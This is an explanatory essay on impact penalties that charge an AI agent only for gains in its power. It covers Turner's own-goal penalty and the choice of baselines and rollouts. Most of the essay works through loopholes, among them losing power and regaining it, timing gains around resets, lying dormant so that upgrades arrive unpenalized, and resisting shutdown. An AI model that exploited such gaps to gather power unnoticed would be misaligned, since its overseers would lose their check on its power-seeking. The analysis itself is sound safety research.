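# Loopholes in penalties that punish only increases in an AI agent's power

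## How the penalty is computed and why losses of power were left free

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own position in it, more than they would like. Such penalties help because nobody can write a reward function that lists everything its designers care about, and the agent has no reason to respect what the list leaves out. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase in its path. Some penalties are based on the state of the room, and others on the agent's power, which is roughly its capacity to get things done. The theory behind penalizing power is that an agent that gains none is unlikely to do great harm.

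A one-sided penalty applies when the agent's power rises above some reference level, but not when it falls below that level. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, worked out a detailed version in 2020 by revising his earlier penalty, which had applied to both gains and losses. He left losses unpenalized because of two short arguments and a conjecture about what causes catastrophes.

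### States, rewards and attainable utility

These proposals model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s. The agent picks an action a and receives a numerical reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′, possibly with some randomness. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state.

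The optimal value V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect if it followed the best possible policy from s onwards. Turner's term for this is attainable utility. With γ = 0.9, an agent that can collect one point at every step for ever has an attainable utility of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10. Once someone switches it off for good, the figure is 0. A companion quantity, Q(s, a), gives the attainable utility of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

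Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)

Both numbers measure what the agent could achieve, regardless of what it does. A delivery driver with a full tank has the same attainable utility whether or not they plan to leave the depot.

The definitions also need a reference action that stands for doing nothing, called the no-op and written ∅. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that this is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that it is harmless for a cleaning robot but disastrous for a car on a motorway.

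### Measuring power and charging for it

Measured power is whatever number the penalty uses to stand for the agent's power. Usually it is attainable utility for one or more goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the definition that Turner and several co-authors adopted in a 2021 paper, which averages over many possible goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

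Here reward depends only on the state. The subtraction removes the reward the agent gets for being in its current state, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For the agent above, with a single goal worth one point per step, the formula gives (0.1/0.9) × (10 − 1) = 1, which is the reward it can secure per step.

Averaging over goals is only one way to measure power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that "power" can mean the ability to bring about what you yourself want, or an ability that does not depend on your particular aims. The second sense is useful for predicting an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. Designers who wrote the reward function can use the first, as Turner's final formula does.

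Given a measure P, the general penalty is

penalty = λ × f(P now − P in the baseline state)

where the baseline state supplies the reference level and the penalty weight λ sets how heavily the result counts against the reward. The function f decides which direction costs something. A two-sided penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, a one-sided penalty uses max(difference, 0), and a decrease-only penalty uses max(−difference, 0). Suppose the reference level is 10 and λ is 1. A rise to 12 costs 2 under the two-sided and one-sided penalties and nothing under the decrease-only one. A fall to 7 costs 3 under the two-sided and decrease-only penalties and nothing under the one-sided one. (Anyone comparing papers should check the order of subtraction. Krakovna and colleagues subtract the current value from the baseline value, so the expression max(d, 0) in their paper charges decreases.)

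Researchers have combined these shared parts in different ways. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measure penalizes only decreases, averaging how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) likewise punishes only actions that leave values lower than inaction would have. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses a two-sided penalty, which averages the absolute changes in a set of auxiliary utilities, as one of five ranked components of an agent's utility.

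The penalty's weight, λ, must be large enough to keep the agent from doing damage but small enough to let it act. Turner recommends starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could jump straight from an inert agent to a dangerous one. Turner's condition for using this procedure is that the penalty should be much larger, say ten times larger, for catastrophic plans than for the most power-seeking plan the designers would still accept.

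### Four baselines

The baseline decides what counts as a change, and also how often the agent pays for it.

The simplest reference is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began work. The agent is then penalized at every step that its power stays above its starting level. But the world also changes on its own. In a test environment by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi travels down a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent whose penalty compares the world with its starting state has a motive to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would irreversibly change the world from that state.

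Using inaction since the start as the baseline removes that motive. The penalty then compares the current state with the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing from the beginning, so the agent isn't penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. But a lasting difference between the two states is still penalized at every step, which creates a different problem. An agent that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt keeps being penalized because the vase is intact, when it would have broken had the agent done nothing. The agent can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

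*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid this. At each step, the reference state is the one the agent would be in if it had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized for a gain when it makes it, and from the next step on the reference state includes that gain too. This comparison misses delayed effects unless the designers add a forecast called an inaction rollout.

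Another possible baseline is the previous state, meaning the world just before the action. With this baseline, the agent is also penalized for a lasting gap only once, when it opens. Unlike the stepwise inaction baseline, this one counts every change during the step as the agent's doing, whatever caused it. Nayebi's penalty in effect uses this baseline, because his symbolic no-op leaves the state unchanged.

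An invented example shows how far the four differ. The penalty is one-sided with λ = 1, and there is no discounting. In one case, the agent raises its power from 10 to 15 at the first step and keeps it there for four steps, while nothing else in the world changes. In the other, the agent does nothing while its power rises by 1 per step, as it might for a robot whose solar battery is charging.

| Baseline | How often a lasting gap costs something | Total charge, gain of 5 held for four steps | Total charge, idle agent, drift of 1 per step |
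|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Every step | 20 | 10 |
| Inaction since the start | Every step | 20 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Once | 5 | 0 |
| Previous state | Once | 5 | 4 |

The choice of baseline also affects the agent's incentive to resist shutdown. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika 2020; Vika is Victoria Krakovna's forum name) compares the first three baselines, and a reader proposed the fourth in the comments. Turner replied that he liked the proposal but that it gives the agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown, because the agent could stay on and being switched off would therefore count as an enormous drop in power. His objection assumes that the penalty applies to losses. If the penalty applies only to gains and the baseline is the previous state, the agent is penalized neither for shutdown, which reduces its power, nor for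 resisting shutdown, which leaves its power unchanged. Its ordinary reward still favours staying on. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, however, if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, resisting counts as a gain and is penalized, which is one reason to pair a one-sided penalty with an inaction baseline.

### From the original penalty to the own-goal penalty

The penalty in *Conservative Agency* measures power with a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions the agent is not asked to pursue. The formula adds up the absolute differences between Q(s, a) and Q(s, ∅) for each auxiliary goal, divides by the sum of the Q(s, ∅) values so that the units of reward do not matter, and multiplies by λ. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random. They reasoned that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, broken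 equipment in a factory hinders most goals one might pursue there, including what the designers wanted but failed to write down.

They gave a specific reason for penalizing gains as well as losses. If the agent predicts that doing nothing will lead to shutdown, it could hide somewhere in the factory. Hiding raises its attainable utilities compared with being off, so a decrease-only penalty would let it hide without penalty. The argument is sound, but it only shows that gains should be penalized. Penalizing losses was meant to protect equipment, vases and other people's possible goals from a careless agent.

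In 2020 Turner asked what would happen if the agent could compute optimal policies instantly, and he made four changes to the formula. In a hypothetical example that illustrates all four, a robot runs a press and earns one point for each part it makes, with γ = 0.9.

| Action | Reward now | V of the next state | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Make a part | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Install a second press | 0 | 12 | 10.8 |
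| Run the press past its limits | 1.5 | 8 | 8.7 |

Installing the second press is the best move for an agent with no penalty, so V(s) = 10.8.

Turner's first change was to measure power by the agent's ability to achieve its own assigned goal R, instead of auxiliary goals. With auxiliary goals, a capable agent could find plans that make it far better at R while leaving its auxiliary attainable utility unchanged. For example, if the auxiliary goal is survival, the agent might build a machine that intervenes whenever the agent starts optimising for survival, keeping its survival prospects at their old level. It could then gain any amount of real power without being penalised. If the penalty uses R itself, any improvement in the agent's ability to achieve R counts as an increase in power. Turner added that the agent's prospects under the penalised reward can never exceed its prospects under R,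 because the penalty only subtracts, so limiting its prospects under R also limits its prospects under the penalised reward.

In the example, this version still penalizes the robot for making a part, by λ × (10 − 9)/9 ≈ 0.11λ, although doing so leaves it exactly as powerful as doing nothing would, since the next state is worth 10 either way. The penalty comes from the immediate reward, which is a component of Q. Turner therefore removed the immediate reward and compared only the expected V of the next states, so making an ordinary part is no longer penalized. However, the penalty also no longer restrains anything the agent can grab within a single step, so the design is safe only if grabbing single-step reward is safe. Turner credits Evan Hubinger with noticing this drawback.

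Turner next replaced the divisor, Q(s, ∅), with V(s) − Q(s, ∅), the amount the agent gives up by doing nothing for one step. Dividing by Q(s, ∅) made the penalty shrink as the agent grew stronger, when it should do the opposite. Turner also thought that equal steps in attainable utility are not equal steps in power. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, an agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking control away from people. If the new divisor is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, so the agent does nothing. In the earlier example, the divisor falls from 9 to 1.8, and the penalty for the second press rises from 0.22λ to 1.11λ. Agents can manipulate this divisor, as discussed later.

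Last, he stopped charging decreases. The result, his equation 5, is the own-goal penalty. The agent's adjusted reward is

R(s, a) − λ × max(expected V after a − expected V after ∅, 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

The charges for the three productive actions, in multiples of λ, develop like this:

| Version of the penalty | Make a part | Install a second press | Run the press past its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
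| Own goal in place of auxiliary goals | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Immediate reward ignored | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| New divisor | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Decreases dropped | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |

With λ = 1, the second press now brings an adjusted reward of 0 − 1.11 = −1.11 in this step, and an ordinary part brings 1. Running the press past its limits brings the full 1.5. Before the last change it would have brought 0.39. (The agent still adds up adjusted rewards over its whole future, so one step's figures do not settle what it does.)

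The figure 1.11 is 1/γ, which is the most the fraction in the formula can be when an action gives at least as much immediate reward as doing nothing. With γ close to 1, the penalty is then at most about λ, and Turner remarks that it is generally no larger than λ. When the best available action gives exactly the same immediate reward as inaction, as with the second press, its penalty is λ/γ however small the gain in power is. Equation 5 is thus a relative measure of how much of the available advantage over inaction the agent is taking in the form of future power.

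The choice of ∅ remained open. Turner believed that almost any action would work, even a random one, as long as it did not systematically help the agent reach its goal.

### The case for charging nothing

Turner's first reason for not penalizing decreases is that the agent is already trying to get R-reward. When its attainable utility for R falls, it loses something it cares about, so a penalty would be redundant. The switch to the agent's own goal made penalizing decreases seem unnecessary. The original penalty used thirty random goals, which the agent has no stake in keeping attainable. Without a penalty for decreases, it could make all of them unattainable without losing anything it cares about.

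Turner's other reason is that mild behaviour often lowers attainable utility. Designers want an agent that will settle for a modest plan, such as slightly improving a paperclip machine, even when the optimal policy might be to build factories and copy itself. Many modest plans leave the agent less able to pursue R than it could have been. Completing a task can also lower attainable utility when its reward can be earned only once. Suppose a one-time delivery is worth 5 points, again with γ = 0.9. The agent's attainable utility is 5 before the delivery and 0 afterwards. Waiting one step has a Q of 4.5, so the divisor is 0.5, and a two-sided version of the formula would penalize the agent 5/0.5 = 10 times λ for delivering. At any λ above 0.5 it would never deliver. The one-sided formula does not penalize the delivery at all. These illustrative numbers are not Turner's, but they suggest that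 he could hardly have kept the penalty on losses once he had adopted the new divisor.

Neither argument shows that losses are harmless to other people. That part of the case rests on a conjecture Turner had published shortly before, under his forum name, in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020): "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." He defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. He derives the conjecture from two claims: people's long-run prospects remain fairly good as long as they keep control over the future, and, realistically, an agent has a motive to take that control away only if it wants the power for its own goal. If both claims hold, an agent that does not want power has no motive to cause a catastrophe, so it is enough to penalize gains.

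Turner offered this as an informal claim and listed exceptions. An agent whose reward function values harm for its own sake would be catastrophic without seeking power, and an AI that mismanages a power grid could accidentally start a war. Joe Collman, commenting on the post, found a gap in the wording. People teleported to the moon tend to die because they lack oxygen, but that doesn't mean oxygen would save them. The design needs a stronger claim, that if an optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. This version is harder to defend, but it is the one Turner meant, leaving aside goals that are evil in themselves.

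Another reader described an assistant that is meant to keep its owner healthy but gets the highest reward when the owner is dead, because a dead person cannot fall ill. Killing the owner gains the assistant no power and probably loses it some, because other people would switch it off. Turner agreed that the agent might do such things, but said that they are not catastrophes in his sense and that, apart from such cases, agents have reason to kill mostly when it brings them power. This answer is consistent, and it shows how much harm the one-sided penalty is no longer meant to prevent. In the discussion under Vika's post, he distinguished two purposes for an impact measure, stopping catastrophic power-seeking and preventing ordinary side effects. He said he concentrated on the first because the second is hopeless without it.

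It is disputed whether power-seeking is as common as the conjecture supposes. The 2021 paper by Turner and his co-authors proves that states which leave more options open give an agent more power under most ways of reassigning rewards to states, and that in suitable environments actions leading to such states tend to be optimal. Thorstad accepts the theorems but disputes what people infer from them. He argues that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help with many goals, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people, for example, have uses for money but do not rob banks. He also argues that if the single shutdown state were replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep, the same theorem would imply that most agents will tend to enter that network and stay there.

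Thorstad's criticism concerns how much harm there is for a power penalty to prevent. It does not affect the step that justifies leaving losses of power free, because that step concerns how catastrophes would happen. The theorems do not establish that step, because they describe agents that maximise a plain reward. An agent under equation 5 maximises a reward with a penalty attached, so it has a strong incentive to study the penalty.

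Turner did not present the formula as finished, and said in discussion that he did not consider it safe for a highly capable system. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), states that it offers no approach that reliably keeps agents from seeking power.

His first reason assumes that every loss of attainable utility is a real sacrifice for the agent, which may not be true. The agent maximises reward minus penalty, and power affects both terms. More power can bring more reward later, but increases in measured power are penalised. If a loss is brief, or lowers the agent's measured power more than its actual ability to earn reward, the agent might give up very little reward and still reduce its later penalties.

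## Losing power and then regaining it

The simplest way for an agent to exploit a penalty on only increases in power is to give up some power, which is not penalized, and take it back later. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, where the agent is penalized once for each gain, this leaves the agent worse off. It can benefit the agent if the reference level stays fixed, if the designers measure power only occasionally, or if the power comes back without the agent doing anything.

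### What a cycle costs

Suppose the world is static, so that doing nothing leaves the agent's power unchanged. The agent lets its power fall by d and then raises it by d. A two-sided penalty is λd for the fall and λd for the rise, or 2λd in total. A one-sided penalty is λd, all for the rise. A third design subtracts λd for the fall, so the total is zero. The table gives the penalties for four routes from a starting power of 10, with λ = 1 and no discounting. The figures follow from the definitions and are not published findings.

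| Route | Two-sided | One-sided | One-sided with refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall to 7, return to 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Rise straight to 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fall to 7, then rise to 15 | 11 | 8 | 5 |

The one-sided penalty applies to every increase in the agent's power and gives no credit for decreases. The total penalty is λ times the net change in power plus λ times all the power the agent lost on the way. An agent that wants to end at 15 should therefore go there directly, and one that wants to stay at 10 should avoid losing power and regaining it.

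Losing power and then regaining it also adds at least one penalty that the agent could have avoided under Turner's equation 5, where even a tiny gain in power can incur a penalty of λ/γ.

The rule also penalizes some harmless work. A robot that drains its battery on a job and then plugs itself in has lost power and regained it, so it receives a penalty for every recharge. If the same robot has a solar panel, it receives no penalty, because the battery would also have filled up if the robot had stood idle. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer recoveries that happen by themselves.

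### The bicycle that rode in circles

In a well-known reinforcement learning case, a one-sided rule rewarded going round in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance and to reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

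Klassen's (2016) slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, named after the paper they present, illustrate the problem with a short row of states. Every move loses the agent 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. The agent can repeat this for ever and earn more than it would by collecting the 100 once.

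The bicycle agent received a reward for each advance but no penalty for each retreat, so it could accumulate reward without limit by repeating the two. A one-sided power penalty has the opposite sign. It penalizes each gain in power and gives no credit for losses, so an agent that repeatedly loses and regains power accumulates penalties without limit.

The paper behind the slides, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the standard cure for the bicycle. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move the quantity

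F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step back now subtracts 3 extra points, so going forward and back loses 2 points overall. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal, because it lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and so leaves their ranking unchanged. They also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may lead to policies that are suboptimal for the original task.

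The same result is a drawback for a penalty, which is meant to change the optimal policy. Suppose designers find it unfair that a robot is penalized each time it recharges, and decide to credit it for losses of power at the same rate. If they make no adjustment for discounting and γ = 0.9, an agent that gives up 3 units now and regains them seven steps later receives 3λ now and a later penalty worth 3λ × 0.9⁷, or about 1.43λ, in today's terms, for a net gain of about 1.57λ. The designers can remove this gain by multiplying the new level of power by γ before subtracting the old one. But the penalty then has exactly the form of F, with Φ equal to −λ times measured power, so in a task without an end the agent will seek as much power as it would with no penalty.

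For example, suppose λ = 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's power stays at 10 forever. The adjusted penalty is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every step, which is a small reward, and the discounted total is −10. If the agent's power instead jumps to 15 at the first step, the penalty for that step is 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5. The agent then receives a reward of 1.5 per step for as long as its power stays at 15. If it stays there forever, those rewards are worth 13.5 when discounted to the first step, so the total penalty is again −10.

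### Checking power only at the end

In tasks that end, by contrast, a term for the last state remains in the total penalty. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, used this principle to build a side-effects penalty from a distance between states, and proved that the penalty's total depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, give the penalty at each step as γ times the agent's new distance from the baseline, minus the old distance. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γᵀ times the final distance.

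Comparing only the final state with the starting state works well for vases and furniture, because a robot can move a chair to clean under it as long as it puts the chair back. It works less well for power, because an agent can do lasting things with power that it holds only briefly. Suppose an agent's measured power rises from 10 to 100 at the second step, stays there while the agent uses it, and returns to 10 before the episode ends. A final check would show no difference, whereas a one-sided penalty with the stepwise baseline would have been 90λ at the second step.

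A final check that penalizes both increases and decreases in power has the same loophole, but the agent has to bring its power back to exactly 10. If it overshoots and ends at 2, it incurs a penalty for the difference. A check that penalizes only increases allows any final level of 10 or less, so the agent can get rid of its power by crude means, even by destroying itself once the work is done.

Discounting weakens the check further. With γ = 0.9, a gap that remains after 50 steps counts for about half a percent of its size. An agent that can prolong the episode can keep the power and receive only a small penalty.

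### Fixed and re-recorded reference levels

With a fixed reference level, such as the agent's power when it started work, the penalty depends only on how the agent's current power compares with that level. If its power falls from 10 to 4 and then climbs back to 10, the agent incurs no penalty because its power never exceeds the reference. Under the stepwise baseline, the climb would have incurred a penalty of 6λ.

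Regaining lost power without penalty only returns the agent to where it was, so it benefits only if it comes back with a different kind of power. For example, a warehouse robot might have a measured power of 10 that rests mostly on its forklift. It gives up the forklift, which lowers its power to 4, and then gains access to the company's payment account, which brings it back to 10. The designers might mind the second arrangement far more than the first, but a one-sided penalty on total power does not penalize the exchange.

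Measuring power with several auxiliary goals helps here if each goal is compared with its own reference level. The general formula from Krakovna and colleagues applies the function f, which determines which direction of change is penalized, to each goal separately and then takes the weighted sum. Suppose one goal is about moving goods and the other about spending money, each with a reference level of 10. After the exchange, they stand at 4 and 16. Averaging them first gives 10, so there is no penalty. Comparing each goal first gives a gain of 6 on one of the two, which averages to a penalty of 3λ at every step. This fix doesn't work for the own-goal penalty, because it has only one number to compare.

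Designers may also want to reset the reference level from time to time, so that a robot isn't penalised forever for better tools it received last year. But if the penalty applies at every step and the reference level is reset at the start of each task, the agent has a reason to gain power late in a task. In a task of 100 steps, a gain of 5 in the first step adds up to a penalty of 500λ by the end. The same gain in the last step adds only 5λ, and it becomes part of the reference level for the next task. If the reset happens after the last penalty is applied, a gain made between the two is not penalised at all.

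The agent need not even keep the extra power once the designers have recorded it. With the reference level at 15, it can fall back to 10 and return to 15 whenever that is useful, free of charge. (The same arrangement punishes an agent that happens to be weak at the moment of recording, because it then starts the next task with a lower limit. Losses are no longer quite free, and the agent has a reason to recover before the task ends.)

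Vika proposed a baseline of this general kind for side effects. It compares the world with what it would have become if the agent had done nothing since it last received a task reward. She assumed that such rewards are rare and that none of them are intermediate bonuses. The agent largely controls when a reward arrives, so under a one-sided power penalty it could finish all but the last move of its task, acquire what it wants, and then make the last move. It would then be penalized for one step instead of thirty. Vika specified that the design still needs forecasts of delayed effects each time the baseline resets. Without them, the agent could arrange for the power to arrive just after a reset and avoid the penalty entirely.

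### Power that returns by itself

A gain in power that needs no further action is the most serious problem for the stepwise inaction baseline. If power returns while the agent does nothing, it returns in the baseline too, so the difference between the two outcomes is zero.

The agent still has to start its recovery, and that action is penalized if it immediately raises measured power. A long enough period of weakness before the recovery avoids this penalty. For example, an agent that earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.9 has a measured power of 10. It sends its hardware away for an upgrade, lies dormant for seven steps while earning nothing, and then earns 2 points per step. Earning 2 points per step is worth 20 when it begins, but seven steps earlier it is worth only 20 × 0.9⁷, or about 9.6. Since 9.6 is less than 10, ordering the upgrade counts as a loss of power and incurs no penalty.

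While the agent sleeps, its measured power climbs from 9.6 to 10.6, then to 11.8, and eventually to 20. These increases incur no penalty, because nothing the dormant agent could do would make a difference. It wakes up with twice its old power. If it had been dormant for only six steps, its measured power would have been 10.6 when it ordered the upgrade, and the penalty would have been 0.6λ.

The delay the agent needs grows only logarithmically with the gain in power. To multiply its power by m without being penalized, it must lie dormant for at least ln m / ln(1/γ) steps. At γ = 0.9, that is 7 steps for a doubling, 22 for a tenfold gain and 66 for a thousandfold gain. Measuring power with a higher γ lengthens the delay, but only by a constant factor. At γ = 0.99, the same gains take 69, 230 and 688 steps. These results, too, are derived from the definitions and not taken from the literature.

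The agent would not want this trade if its own goal assigned the same values as the penalty, because it would be exchanging something worth 10 for something worth 9.6. It benefits only when its own goal places a higher value on the later power than the penalty's measure does. This could happen if the auxiliary goals use a discount factor of 0.9 and the agent's task uses 0.99, which would make the old position worth 100 for the task and the upgrade about 186. It could also happen if the task gives all its reward on a single distant date, so that seven idle steps now don't reduce that reward.

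The own-goal penalty does not rule this out, even though its measure and goal are the same. It measures what the agent could earn if it ignored the penalty, and a penalized agent may be unable to earn that much. Consider a robot that makes one part per step and could spend one step installing a second press, after which it would make two. Its attainable utility is 0.9 × 20 = 18, the value of its best plan without the penalty. Installing the press raises this to 20, and equation 5 gives a penalty of 1.11λ. Suppose the robot instead orders the press from a supplier, who installs it one step later while the robot stands idle. Its attainable utility is 18 after the order and would also have been 18 if it had done nothing, so there is no penalty.

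With λ = 2, installing the press directly is worth 18 − 2.2 = 15.8 to the robot, ordering it is worth 16.2, and carrying on with one press is worth 10, so the robot will order it. In this example, the penalty only delays the new press by one step. Raising λ by any amount makes no difference to this plan, because the plan's penalty is λ times zero.

### Forecasting delayed effects

The second press escapes the penalty because installing it is compared with doing nothing for one step and then acting as well as possible, which includes installing the press. The penalty therefore covers only the advantage of acting now over acting one step later.

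Turner and colleagues used an off-switch example to describe this weakness in their original two-sided penalty. An agent will be permanently shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two time steps. Its only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step in which the agent is on. Disabling the switch immediately has a value of 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing at first has a value of γ/(1 − γ), because the agent can still disable the switch at the second step. With γ = 0.9, these values are 10 and 9, so the agent is penalized for 1 unit of power, and the difference is 1 for any γ. If the penalty instead compared disabling the switch with staying passive and being shut down, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this example.

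An inaction rollout makes that comparison. It uses a model of the environment to forecast what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and what happens if it does nothing from the start. In the off-switch example, the agent is still on at the end of the first forecast and off at the end of the second, so disabling the switch incurs the large penalty. In the example of the second press, one more idle step is enough for the ordered press to be in place. The robot's attainable utility is then 20, compared with 18 without the order, so ordering is now penalized as much as installing.

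Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single future moment, and in their experiments the planning agents looked ahead to the ninth time step. Krakovna and colleagues objected that this comparison ignores whatever happens later. If the comparison looks nine idle steps ahead, the dormant agent needs to sleep for 16 steps instead of 7. Like a final check, a comparison at one moment also misses power that the agent gains immediately and loses before that moment.

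Krakovna and colleagues therefore take all future steps into account. Their rollout value is a weighted average of the agent's attainable utility along the forecast, with weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on for γ = 0.9. They compute this average for the action and for inaction, subtract one from the other, and only then apply f. This order of operations leaves an opening. Under a one-sided penalty, the weak early steps of the forecast pull the average down and cancel the strong later ones. (Their own penalty charges decreases, so there an early gain would hide a later loss.)

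With n dormant steps before the doubled income begins, the rollout value is 20 × 0.9ⁿ × (1 + 0.1n), which falls below 10 at n = 16. The agent has to stay dormant more than twice as long as before, but it again incurs no penalty.

Designers can close this loophole by applying f at each step of the forecast and then averaging the results. Gains at later steps then count in full, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. The next table gives the penalty for ordering the upgrade, in multiples of λ.

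| Dormant steps | No rollout | Average first, then f | f at each step, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.63 | 7.01 | 7.01 |
| 7 | 0 | 6.26 | 6.31 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.29 | 2.71 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 2.44 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

The penalty in the last column never reaches zero, but it shrinks by a tenth with each step of delay. If the agent discounts the future at the same rate, the reward it is waiting for loses value just as quickly, so waiting gains it nothing. An agent that discounts the future more slowly than the measure does can still reduce the penalty relative to the reward by waiting. The fix also penalizes some harmless plans, because an action that merely brings a recovery forward now counts as a gain for the steps in between, and a later shortfall does not offset it.

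Lindner and colleagues raise a different objection to inaction rollouts, which assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. A robot about to jump is therefore predicted to crash, because the forecast leaves out the actions it would take to prepare its landing. The researchers suggest forecasting with another policy, such as the one the agent is following. Under a one-sided penalty, taking off looks like a loss of power and is not penalized. Once the robot is in the air, landing properly is penalized because it looks like a large gain compared with crashing.

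A forecast based on the agent's actual policy would remove this oddity, but it would also bring back part of the earlier problem, because the agent could be penalized twice for the same gain. The forecast would have to include the agent's later moves, which the stepwise penalty will penalize separately when they happen.

### Giving power back

An agent is offsetting when it undoes its own work to reduce its penalty. In the standard example, it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world, where taking the vase off the belt earned 50 points and the episode lasted 20 steps. With a baseline of inaction since the start, agents under the discounted reachability penalties collected the points and then returned the vase to the belt. With the stepwise baseline, none of the penalties they tested led to offsetting.

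Some decrease-only penalties avoided offsetting even with the older baseline because they used an undiscounted measure, which counts only whether a state is reachable, not how long it takes to reach. The agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off closed no options and created no penalty to offset. A penalty on gains would not avoid offsetting if one of its auxiliary goals needs an intact vase. Saving the vase would then count as a lasting gain, and breaking it would be an unpenalized loss that ends the penalties for that gain. This follows from the formula; Krakovna and colleagues did not test a penalty on gains alone.

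The stepwise baseline is the natural choice for a one-sided penalty, but it removes useful offsetting along with the harmful kind. Vika gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. Once opened, the open door becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it.

Vika's second example shows that rollouts do not help. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and further along the road a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the car does nothing after accelerating, it will hit the pedestrian. The rollout correctly predicts this, so the agent receives the penalty for the collision when it accelerates, and the penalty is the same whether or not it later brakes. By the time the car reaches the light, it will drive on if the agent does nothing, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking may well add one. Vika concludes that there is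 a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding harmful offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting by penalizing each action only once, when the agent takes it. For the same reason, the agent gets no credit for preventing an effect for which it has already been penalized.

The same tradeoff applies to power. Suppose a robot needs 5 additional units of power for each of three jobs, with quiet periods in between. Under the one-sided penalty with a stepwise baseline, its total penalty is 5λ if it acquires the power once and keeps it, but 15λ if it gives the power back after each job, as its designers would probably prefer. Penalizing every reacquisition therefore discourages cycles of losing and regaining power, but it also encourages the robot to keep power between jobs. Under a fixed baseline, the robot is penalized for every step during which it holds the additional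 power, so it has a reason to return it promptly. But that baseline also lets the robot regain lost power up to the reference level without penalty.

Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans its behaviour over a whole period and compares it with inaction over the same period. This gives the agent a reason to clean up within that period, but none to undo older changes. They think this may be about right. It is good for an agent to close the door on its way out, but reversing an old change can do serious harm because people may have made decisions that rely on it. A company that has run its payroll through an AI agent for a year would not want the agent to suddenly drop the job to lower its measured power. Under a one-sided penalty, the agent could do this without being penalised. Even with the compromise, the agent could still offset harmfully within the period and cause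 delayed effects after it.

Vika prefers to keep the baseline of inaction since the start and to deal with harmful offsetting through the task reward. If the agent receives its reward for every step in which the vase is intact, rather than once for rescuing it, then breaking the vase loses the agent more reward than it avoids in penalties. Lindner and colleagues object, first, that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the rewarded states and ignore their side effects. Second, many tasks have no finished state to reward. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done has a new reason to resist being switched off.

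The last objection is serious for a penalty meant to limit power. The agent would still be penalized for resisting shutdown, but the continuing reward would offset more of the penalty.

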